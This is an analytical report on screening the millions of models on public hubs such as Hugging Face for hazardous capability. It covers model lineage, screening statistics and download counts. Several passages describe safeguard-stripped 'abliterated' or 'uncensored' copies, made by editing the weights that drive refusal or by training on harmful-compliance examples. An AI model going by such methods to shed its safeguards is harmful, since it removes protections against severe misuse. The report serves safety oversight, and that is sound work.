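# Screening the Models on Public Hubs for Hazardous Capability: Is It Feasible?

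## What model hubs hold and what a screen would look for

A model hub is a public website that stores trained AI models for anyone to download. The largest is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. Some are language models like those behind chatbots. Others transcribe speech, generate images, forecast time series or work on protein and genome sequences. A great many are modified copies of a much smaller number of open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does).

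Almost nobody has tested the models on public hubs for abilities that could help a user make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Proper tests take experts and time, so any attempt to cover a hub would have to start with information that is easy to collect, such as a model's download count, its uploader's description, the model it descends from, and its score on a short automatic test. Whether this information could identify the few models that deserve an expert's attention depends on what the hub contains and what counts as dangerous.

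### Repositories, parents and derivatives

Each entry on the hub is a repository, which in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* means a set of files stored with the history of changes to them. A model repository typically contains the weights (by far the largest files), a small configuration file that sets out the model's architecture, and a text file that the site displays as the model card, or description page. In *Model Cards*, a guide for uploaders, Hugging Face asks for the model's intended uses and limits, its training data and its evaluation results. The card begins with structured fields for details such as language, licence, training datasets and base model, which the hub turns into tags that visitors can filter by. The uploader or their software fills in these fields.

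A derivative starts from the weights of another model, called the base model or parent. Developers make derivatives in four main ways, only some of which can add an ability.

To make a fine-tune, a developer continues training the parent model on new examples, such as medical dialogues or computer code. Each training step shifts the weights slightly so that the model's output moves closer to the examples. The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the parent's.

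An adapter achieves a similar effect with a much smaller file. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a few extra ones. In a common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to a large weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the computer uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter does nothing until a user loads it with its parent, but a safety check can treat it as a fine-tune.

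Simple quantisation involves no training. Software rounds every weight to a coarser scale, for example from 16 bits to 4, and the model loses some accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which the hub lists at 28 billion parameters (individual weights), needs about 56 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 14 at 4, so the smaller version can run on a good desktop machine instead of a server. Many quantised copies come as GGUF files, a format for running models on ordinary computers.

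A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones with the same architecture. The simplest method is a weighted average, in which each new weight is αa + (1 − α)b, where a and b are the corresponding weights of the two parent models and α sets the mix. This takes no training data and little computing power, but it is hard to predict which of the parents' skills the merged model will keep.

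The card's base-model field links a derivative to its parent. The hub infers which of the four relations applies, although Hugging Face explains that uploaders can also set it themselves. Following these links from model to model produces family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for all 1.86 million models public on the hub at the time of their snapshot.

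One of the families they drew starts with granite-3.1, a language model from IBM. It had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations. The quantisations and three of the fine-tunes had no children of their own. The other two fine-tunes did, one many more than the other, and the full tree covered five generations and 147 models. This means that 128 of the 146 derivatives descend from IBM's model through just two fine-tunes, which is useful to know when planning to check such a family.

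### Three million repositories, far fewer models

Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, counted more than two million public models on the hub in 2025. Its summer report, as relayed by 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, gives 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, or about 2,500 new models a day. The October total implies that the pace has held, with some 230,000 more in roughly three months. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of September's new repositories, counting datasets and apps as well as models.

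In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia, the chip maker he heads, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users.

These totals count repositories, so they overstate the number of different models. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantised versions in a separate repository, so one model may appear as the original, as its developer's compact version, and many times as other people's conversions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes the organisations that quantise, fine-tune and repackage models as a new layer between the developers of base models and their users.

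Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, treat about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation of the open ecosystem. That is roughly one for every 2,100 repositories in the October total, though the comparison is loose because the total also includes image, speech and other models. The largest family is Alibaba's Qwen. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000. These counts depend on which models are included. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

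Most of these repositories get hardly any downloads, but 2,500 new ones arrive each day. Spending even one hour of expert time on each would take more than 300 people working full-time.

### How close open weights are to the best closed models

Copies are worth checking mainly because the parent models are no longer weak. The autumn report estimates that leading open-weight models reach a given score on a composite of benchmarks two to five months after closed models, which companies keep on their own servers and rent out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, and 4.4 months on the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

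Such averages hide a large difference between fields. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, 凤凰网 reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, against 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74 per cent for the top-scoring model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent, and most of the other open models less than 10. Neither test measures the ability to do harm, but software skill is close to what a network attacker needs, and scientific skill is closer to what a maker of biological weapons needs. For general language models, the case for worrying about open derivatives therefore currently looks stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

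The lag matters because developers have more control over a closed model than over open weights. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its owner can block requests, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model. When open weights reach the same level some months later, anyone can retrain them, and nobody can recall the copies.

### What counts as hazardous

A hazardous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause severe harm, whether or not the model is willing to use it.

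"Severe" excludes much of what people dislike in public models, such as sexual images or abusive chat, though these may break a hub's rules for other reasons. "Materially" calls for comparing what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without it, using search engines, books and the other models already in circulation. A model that can recite a school chemistry textbook, for example, gives a would-be poisoner no information they couldn't find in a library. Because the comparison includes other models, the standard changes over time, and an ability that was a real addition two years ago may add nothing today if a dozen older models share it.

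The final clause separates ability from willingness. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training changes their behaviour and can leave the knowledge needed to answer in the weights.

With that definition in hand, the contents of a hub fall into four cases that call for different treatment.

The easiest uploads to screen are repackaged copies, such as quantisations, conversions to another file format and plain re-uploads, which are made without further training. Quantisation may make a model slightly worse than its parent, and it may also let people with cheaper hardware use the parent's abilities. That wider access is a reason to care about the parent's result, but a poor reason to repeat the test. The parent's evaluation can be applied to the copy, provided that somebody has confirmed that it is a copy.

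Hubs also hold many models with their safeguards removed, and these are popular. Four of the thirty entries on the first page of the October trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Uploaders use "abliterated" to mean that a model's weights have been edited to suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing. Two of the four were versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. Judging only by their names, they appear to be copies of the original with refusals removed and no knowledge added, which makes them hard to classify under the definition.

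A copy of a model with its safeguards removed is exactly as hazardous as its parent, because removing them creates no new capability for an expert to evaluate. If the parent could guide a novice through an attack on an industrial control system once its refusals were out of the way, it already has a hazardous capability, and so does the copy. If it could not, the copy will answer the same request readily but badly, and nobody is in more danger than before.

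It is sounder to rate a parent model by what it can do once its safeguards are stripped, and to let stripped copies inherit that rating. A person without technical skill cannot strip the safeguards from DeepSeek's model but can download a version that somebody else has stripped. For that person the copy is a material help and the parent is not, and the definition speaks of helping "someone". This would be a decisive reason to rate the two separately if stripping were difficult and stripped copies rare, but one competent person has to do the work only once. On the trending list, the last change to DeepSeek's original was eleven days old and the last change to one of the "uncensored" copies was ten days old. When the interval between a model and its stripped version can be that short, it makes little sense to credit the parent with safeguards that its users can so easily avoid. If nobody has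 evaluated the family, one full evaluation will serve for both, and the stripped copy may be the better one to test because refusals will not interfere with the measurement.

A careless comparison between a copy and its parent will make the removal of refusals look like new knowledge. Suppose the parent answers only ten of 100 dangerous questions and gets six right, while the copy answers all of them and gets 58 right. The score has risen almost tenfold, though the copy may have learned nothing. Both models might score 70 on harmless questions about the same underlying science, which neither refuses. However, some uploaders remove refusals by further training, using examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. If those examples contain technical detail that the parent lacked, the training does more than remove refusals.

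When a fine-tune has learned a new skill, its parent's evaluation is no longer enough, even if that evaluation found nothing hazardous. A developer might train a general model on virology papers, or have it practise thousands of hacking exercises in which a program checks each attempt. Small size offers little protection, because fine-tuning for a particular task often quickly narrows the gap between small models and the leading ones, as Hugging Face notes in its spring report. Most fine-tunes have harmless purposes. Qwen3.5-4B-3D-Coder, for example, is, judging by its name, a small Qwen model trained to write code for 3D graphics. But the hub lists harmless and dangerous fine-tunes under the same relation, "finetune". Adapters also belong with the fine-tunes that need their own evaluation, as do merges until someone has examined them.

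The last group is biological AI tools, which are models trained mainly on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. A user might enter a protein sequence and get back a predicted structure, an estimate of what a mutation would do, or a new sequence. Many of these tools don't answer questions in words, so they have no refusals to remove, and a written virology quiz would show nothing about them, though it might reveal a good deal about a chat model. The relevant test is what a trained biologist could do with the output. According to 凤凰网, about 14,800 scientific models, a category that includes biological tools, were released on the hub between 1 January and 20 November 2026, up from some 6,200 in the same period of 2025. The hub's task labels do not reliably distinguish biological tools from other models. For example, the October list had Carbon-X, a model from an account named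 HuggingFaceBio, under "Text Generation", the same label that ordinary language models carry.

A repository can fall under several of these cases at once. One entry on the trending list, with about 1.7 million downloads, had a name that began with Qwen3.8-27B and included the labels "Uncensored", "CODER" and "GGUF". Uploaders choose these names themselves, but if this one is accurate, someone has converted the file format, removed the refusals and perhaps trained the model further on code. When cases overlap, it is prudent to treat the model as the case that needs the most scrutiny, which here is a fine-tune with a possible new skill.

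### Screening and full evaluation

Screening sorts many models, with little effort spent on each, to choose the few that get a full evaluation. Screening and full evaluation are used to answer different questions, and mistaking the result of one for that of the other causes much confusion.

In a full evaluation, experts make a serious effort to bring out a model's best performance. They may remove its refusals, connect it to the software tools an attacker would use, allow it many attempts, or train it briefly on the kind of task being tested. They may also compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, which is the closest they come to measuring "material help" directly. This effort is necessary because a low score on a cursory test could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out.

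Screening takes far less effort. A screener reads a tag, looks up a parent model, or runs a test that takes minutes, then ranks the models by priority. Flagging a model means that it seems worth an expert's time, which is a much weaker claim than calling it dangerous. If a model isn't flagged, these quick checks found nothing that stood out.

A screen can be judged by its recall, the share of truly hazardous models that it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged models that are truly hazardous. An expert who reviews a wrongly flagged model will discover the mistake after some wasted work, but a hazardous model that the screen misses stays on the hub, with no further test to reveal it.

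## How staged screening works when hazardous models are rare

A screen doesn't have to be accurate in one step. A screener could run a very cheap filter over every repository on a hub, run a more expensive test on the models that the filter flags, and send only the models that fail both to experts. The case for thinking this feasible has four premises:

1. Hazardous derivatives leave traces in cheap signals such as names, tags and lineage.
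2. Short automated tests can rank the models that those signals pick out, with the hazardous ones near the top.
3. Somebody can bear the cost of every stage, including the full evaluations at the end.
4. Somebody can act on a bad result in a way that reduces the danger.

### What would refute the premises

Many uploaders advertise what they have done to a model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 models that carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. These tags mark the removal of safeguards, so they are mainly a reason to look at the parent model. An uncensored copy of GLM-5.3, for example, deserves attention because Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. Staged screening assumes that hazardous models leave traces in their names, cards or parents.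 The worrying case is an uploader who trains a model on virology protocols and leaves the card blank. Experts could refute the assumption by fully evaluating a random sample of models and showing that the hazardous ones had the same sorts of names, cards and parents as the harmless ones.

The premise about ranking is easier to check. Researchers could give the same few dozen models both a short test and a full evaluation. If the models found hazardous in the full evaluation were scattered throughout the short test's ranking, the premise would be false.

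The cheapest stage of screening can cover an entire hub, at least when the target is malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, which found five malicious models. Malware is easy to scan for because the header of a GGUF file records where the weights end, so a program hidden after that point can be detected without running the model. No part of the file indicates knowledge of virology, so testing for that requires running the model, which is much more expensive. Staged screening becomes too expensive if a screen with acceptable recall flags more models than anyone will pay experts to examine.

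The same five models show how much action can achieve. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, two days after Düzgün's article appeared. One of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models, and anyone who had already downloaded a copy still had it. Hugging Face has been less consistent about models whose capabilities are themselves dangerous. Stokel-Walker reports that it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking but left similar models up, and did not answer questions about the difference. The premise about action would be false if copies routinely spread before anyone responded and the screening result had no other use, such as warning the people who defend the likely targets.

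### Recall, precision and the base rate

Any screen divides models into four groups: hazardous models that it flags (true positives, TP), hazardous models that it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless models that it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless models that it leaves alone (true negatives, TN). Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, a paper on searching large document collections for lawsuits and research reviews, give the usual formulas:

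recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Two other quantities determine how precise a screen will be. The base rate, b, is the share of all models that are hazardous. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless models that the screen wrongly flags, or FP / (FP + TN). If r stands for recall, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a hub has 3,000,000 models, of which 300 are hazardous, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the real number. A filter with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags 270 of the 300. It also flags 1 per cent of the 2,999,700 harmless models, which is 29,997. Precision is therefore 270 / 30,267, or about 0.9 per cent, and an expert working through the flagged models would examine about 111 harmless ones for each hazardous one.

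*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the same base rate in a medical example. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99 per cent accurate, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Axelsson was studying software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, and he concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of screening on the hypothetical hub. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would lift precision only from 0.9 to 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lift it to about 8 per cent.

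That cut may be hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that, two decades after Axelsson's warning, most intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates near 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. Security scans of model hubs flag a similar share of models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the firm Protect AI examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, or about 1.3 per cent. Someone has to review all 51,700, although 1.3 per cent is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the flags are presumably correct.

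The result also depends heavily on the guess that the hub has 300 hazardous models. With 30, the same filter's precision would be about 0.09 per cent, and with 3,000 it would be about 8 per cent.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose that a second filter of the same quality checks only the 30,267 flagged models, and that its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. It keeps 243 of the 270 hazardous models (90 per cent) and about 300 of the harmless ones (1 per cent). Precision rises to about 45 per cent, while recall falls to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). The experts then evaluate 543 models instead of three million.

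*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on testing for tropical diseases, recommends the usual order for such stages, which starts with a test that misses few cases and follows it with one that raises few false alarms. The second test can be more expensive because fewer people need it. On a hub, that would mean a lenient search of names, tags and lineage, followed by a proxy evaluation. The first stage has to be lenient because a case it misses never reaches the second, as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. The 30 hazardous models that the first filter overlooked therefore stay on the hub however good the later stages are.

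The jump to 45 per cent relies on the assumption that the filters' mistakes are unrelated. When they are not, each combined rate is the product of the two separate rates plus an extra term, the covariance, which measures how often the tests err together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, sets out the formulas. The combined false-alarm rate for two equally good filters becomes f² + ρf(1 − f), where ρ is the correlation between their results on harmless models. Recall changes in the same way, with r in place of f. Applied to the hypothetical hub, with the same correlation for hazardous and harmless models, the formulas give:

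| Correlation between the filters | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 300 | 81% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 246 | 3,270 | 82% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 257 | 15,150 | 86% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 270 | 29,997 | 90% | 0.9% |

Recall rises a little as the filters' errors become more correlated, because the filters more often miss the same models instead of different ones. But even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies false alarms by eleven.

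Real tests can be much more correlated than that. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 had a positive first result. If the errors had been independent, about a dozen of the 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. Repeating a test is an extreme case, since whatever caused the first error may still be present the second time. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* therefore recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test.

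Two filters on a hub could easily look different but rely on the same text. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a staged selection on Hugging Face, used to find small fine-tunes for testing a safety patch. The researchers began with about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four base models and reduced them to about 1,300 by keyword. A language model then scored each card on four yes-or-no questions about its documentation of task, method, dataset and safety, and people reviewed the highest-scoring cards. The paper acknowledges that this favours publicly documented models, which suited its purpose. In a hazard screen the same design would be a weakness, because both filters depend on what the uploader wrote, whereas a test that runs the model does not. A dangerous model with an empty card could pass both the keyword search and the card-reading model, while a harmless tool for network defenders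 could be flagged by both because its card repeatedly mentions "exploit".

### Estimating what the screen missed

Experts learn a screen's precision as they work through the flagged models, but not its recall, because the missed models are among the millions that nobody examined. The standard remedy is an audit, in which experts fully evaluate a random sample of the unflagged models to estimate the share of all unflagged models that are hazardous, FN / (FN + TN). Lawyers call this share elusion in document searches.

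Suppose they evaluate 3,000 unflagged models and find nothing hazardous. If the true share of hazardous models among the unflagged is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the use of this "rule of three" in drug regulation to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

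On a hub of three million models, a limit of 0.1 per cent allows for about 3,000 hazardous ones, ten times as many as the hypothetical hub contains. An audit of this size also can't distinguish a good screen from a useless one. After the two independent filters, 57 hazardous models remain unflagged, and a random sample of 3,000 has about a 94 per cent chance of including none of them. If the screen had caught none of the 300 hazardous models, that chance would still be about 74 per cent.

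Larger samples lower the limit on how many hazardous models could remain, but only slowly. Experts would need to evaluate about 30,000 models and find none hazardous to bring the limit down to 300, and nearly 300,000 to bring it down to 30. To be 95 per cent sure that no hazardous model remained, they would have to evaluate 95 per cent of the unflagged models, or about 2.85 million. Cheap tests are a poor substitute for these evaluations because they could miss the same models that the screen missed. Full evaluations can also be wrong. If they recognise only 80 per cent of hazardous models, up to about 3,750 could remain on the hub even after a sample of 3,000 turns up none.

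Borrowing a sample size from another field can therefore mislead. Lawyers often use a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to this number an odd fixation. On a hub of three million models, a margin of 2 percentage points is 60,000 models.

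Repeating an audit until the result is favourable also tends to overstate how much has been found. Lewis and colleagues show this with a team that checks its progress against a random sample of relevant documents and stops once it has found half of the sample. With a sample of ten, the team will on average have found only about 45 per cent of all the relevant documents, because the first favourable result is partly luck. A screener who adjusts a filter after each failed audit and stops at the first pass runs the same risk.

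An audit that finds a hazardous model is much more informative than one that finds none. One hazardous model in a sample of 3,000 suggests very roughly a thousand on the hub, and its name, model card and parent model may show why the screen missed it.

### Finding the worst or certifying the rest

These numbers matter less to someone who only wants to find the worst models. That person can rank the models, have experts start at the top, and stop when the money runs out. Finding a hazardous model is useful even if others remain, just as finding five malicious files was useful whether or not there was a sixth. By this standard the hypothetical two-stage screen does very well, finding 243 hazardous models in 543 evaluations.

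A claim that no hazardous model remains is far harder to support. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* puts the burden of proof on whoever declares a population free of disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of ways to show that cattle are free of a disease, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Veterinary authorities instead choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate the probability that their tests would miss the disease if it were present at that level.

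The equivalent level for models is hard to determine. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, set a level meant to be consistent with an end to transmission, and made it strict because declaring elimination too early would do serious harm. Infections can die out once they are rare enough, but a hazardous model does not, since any number of people can download a single copy. A certificate that allows for 300 hazardous models, or even 30, is therefore of little use, and it would soon be out of date because some 2,500 new models arrive each day.

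Narrower claims are easier to support. A screener could truthfully say that experts had evaluated every fine-tune of one parent model if the family was small enough to test in full. The claim would need careful wording. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and exposed secrets such as passwords, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find no problem. A visitor could easily mistake that label for a judgement of what the model can do.

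### Where to set the threshold

Most filters produce a score, and the screener flags models that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazardous models but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how the loss from a miss, M, compares with the loss from a wasted evaluation, E. If a model has probability p of being hazardous, evaluating it is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)E. When p is small, this is approximately p > E/M.

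Screeners can use the same reasoning to decide whether to use a second filter at all. On the hypothetical hub, the second filter saves the experts from evaluating 29,697 harmless models but misses 27 hazardous ones, or one for every 1,100 wasted evaluations avoided. If a miss is more than 1,100 times as bad as a wasted evaluation, it would be better to skip the second filter and evaluate all 30,267 models, provided there are enough experts. That ratio is plausible for a model that could materially help someone start an epidemic. It is much less plausible when dozens of other models have nearly the same abilities, since catching one of them would prevent little harm.

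A still more cautious screener could run both filters on every model and flag any that either one picks out. If the filters were independent, this would catch 297 of the 300 hazardous models but also flag almost 60,000 harmless ones.

Security researchers disagree about how many false alarms people can handle. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector for malicious computer commands, recommends accepting more false alarms for analysts to sort through in order to avoid missing a real attack. Axelsson expected that security officers would learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. An evaluator who has seen a hundred harmless models in a row may well put less effort into the next one, so a lenient threshold could lose some of the recall it was meant to gain. Slipping a few known hazardous models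 into the queue would show whether this was happening.

The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what happens to a flagged model. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) criticises the tools that American courts use to label defendants as high-risk for violence, because the studies validating them rarely report precision at the threshold in use. If a hub automatically deleted every model the first hypothetical filter flagged, it would delete 111 harmless models for each hazardous one. If a flag only leads to an evaluation, the uploader of a harmless model loses nothing. A hub could therefore use a low threshold for sending models to experts and remove only those the experts found hazardous.

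## Download counts as a filter

A screener can collect download counts for a whole hub without opening any models. The counts are a rough guide to how many people a dangerous model would reach, but a poor guide to which models are capable enough to deserve a test.

### What Hugging Face counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a "query file", by default the repository's configuration file, config.json. Counting every file would inflate the totals for large models, which often come in many pieces. Each GET request, which fetches the file, adds one to the count, as does each HEAD request, which asks only for details such as the file's size. A program that checks whether its saved copy of a model is up to date can therefore register a download without fetching any weights.

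The model download count includes repeated requests from the same person, while for datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all the files one internet address fetches within five minutes count as a single download. Hugging Face sells request-level logs to model publishers, but only for their own repositories, so an outside screener can't tell whether 10,000 model downloads came from 10,000 people or one server.

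Hugging Face acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the download counts of small models. Many software teams run programs that rebuild and test their code after each change, and every run may request the model again. The extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts its downloads at about 1.55 billion in seven months, or 86 for each of the hub's 18 million users.

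For other models, the download count understates use. *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, gives the usual reason, which is that a repository without a recognised query file can show zero downloads even while people fetch the weights. The hub's count also leaves out downloads from mirrors, which are copies on other sites. If a company downloads a model once and rents it out to a million customers, the count rises by only one.

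Quantised copies distort download counts in both directions. Each GGUF file can hold a complete model, so the hub counts every file, and a user who copies a whole repository with ten versions registers ten downloads, though Hugging Face expects most people to take only one file. A larger problem is that copies split a model's downloads across many pages. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. If a model had a thousand such copies with 150 downloads each, the total would be 150,000, but the parent model's page would show none of those downloads and no copy would reach 200.

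Download counts also depend on the period they cover. The hub's standard figure covers the last 30 days, as a reply in *Model download statistics* points out, and the all-time total is a separate field. Even the all-time total can fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a developer who recorded it daily reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue.

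### How concentrated downloads are

Every measurement of how downloads are distributed has found them extremely uneven, but the published figures aren't all consistent. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* counts downloads by account instead of by model. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) gives the most extreme estimate.

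| Source | Date | Denominator | Share of downloads | Models with under 200 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | Autumn 2025 | All downloads on the hub | Top 50 accounts take 80.22% | Not given |
| Kahana and colleagues | January 2026 | More than 2 million models | Top 0.0015% (about 30 models) take 95% | Not given |
| Hugging Face, spring report | March 2026 | About 2 million models | Top 0.01% (200 models) take 49.6% | About half |
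| Summer report, from The AI Wire | August 2026 | 2.96 million repositories | Top 1.5% (about 44,000) take 99.2% | 85.6% |

The spring and summer shares of downloads are compatible, since 200 models can receive half of all downloads while 44,000 receive nearly all of them. The January figure conflicts with both the spring report and the count by account. Thirty models can't receive 95 per cent of downloads if the top 200 receive 49.6 per cent. Those 30 models would also belong to at most 30 accounts, yet the 50 biggest accounts together had only about 80 per cent.

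A different period might explain part of the gap, because Kahana and colleagues use monthly downloads elsewhere in their paper. The paper may also have reported a proportion as a percentage. If 0.0015 is a proportion, it equals 0.15 per cent, or about 3,000 models, and a 95 per cent share of downloads for that many models would fall between the spring and summer figures. This is a guess, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

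The two Hugging Face reports also differ on the share of models with few downloads. In March about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, and in August 85.6 per cent did. Growth can't explain the increase, because if half of the two million earlier models were below 200 and none of the 960,000 added since had reached it, the share would be only about 66 per cent. The downward revisions in June also look far too small to explain the difference, since they were 4 to 10 per cent for the three models in the forum thread.

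Some of these analyses must be counting different things. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. theCUBE Research's figure for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone, over seven months of 2026, is 70 per cent of that total. Before setting a threshold, a screener would have to recalculate the download distribution from the hub's own data.

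### Popularity and ability

If users reliably found the best models, a high download count would be an easy way to identify capable ones. Kahana and colleagues tested this on 2,026 models from four families, whose base models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each family they aimed for 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, taking the 300 most popular of each and 100 more at random. Many failed to download or run. The rest answered 2,500 questions, split equally among school science, common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, short Python programs and school mathematics. The researchers compared models only within each family, so that differences in size wouldn't affect the result.

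They were looking for what they call hidden gems. A hidden gem is outside the top 1 per cent of its family by downloads, is inside the top 1 per cent by score, and beats every model in the most-downloaded 1 per cent.

On every test, each of the four families had a rarely downloaded model that outscored the popular ones. In mathematics, the popular Llama model scored 83.2 per cent and a rarely downloaded derivative scored 96.0. For Mistral, the scores were 40.6 and 80.7. A mathematical fine-tune of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 89.0 per cent, almost matching the popular 7-billion-parameter version at 89.7. Some other gains were slight. In the larger Qwen family, the best model for programming was only 1.2 points ahead, or six questions out of 500, and the top score among several hundred models is usually partly luck. The gains in mathematics for Llama and Mistral are too large for luck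 to explain.

"Rarely downloaded" is relative to the size of a model's family, so in a family of 600 the seventh most popular model is already outside the top 1 per cent. The sample also leaned towards popular models, and the Llama derivative that scored 96.0 is Nvidia's official mathematics fine-tune. The study therefore doesn't establish how many gems would fall below a cut-off such as 200 downloads.

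Popularity was still some guide to performance. On all the tests combined, the best of the popular official versions ranked between about 30th and 62nd in its family, ahead of at least three-quarters of its relatives. A model picked at random scored 11 to 18 points lower. Most people who download the official version get a better model than they would by picking at random, but they don't get the best one, which is what a screener is looking for.

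Kahana and colleagues measured ordinary skills, not hazards. A dangerous fine-tune might resemble their gems in having one skill that extra training has improved and few users have noticed, but high scores in school mathematics are not evidence of skill in virology. Their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are also much smaller than the leading open models of late 2026. The results justify a more modest rule, that no one should treat a low download count as evidence that a model is weak.

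### When one download is enough

The count is more defensible as a measure of reach, but a plain ranking would send experts to the wrong models. According to The AI Wire, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Models with fewer than a billion parameters took 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion took 1 per cent. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that text-generating models accounted for only 17.6 per cent of downloads in the sample analysed. A screener would have to exclude the types of model that pose no plausible hazard, then add up the downloads of all copies of each remaining model.

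Even an accurate count of a model's users is useful as a filter only when harm grows with that number. A model that helps amateurs hack small businesses will do more damage with 100,000 users than with ten. But a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon might do its greatest harm after a single download by a capable attacker, which is the obvious objection to any download threshold.

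This objection assumes that at least some attackers look where other people don't. If attackers downloaded models in the same proportions as everybody else, then on the summer figures the least popular 98.5 per cent of repositories would receive only 0.8 per cent of attackers' downloads, and a screener could ignore those repositories at little risk.

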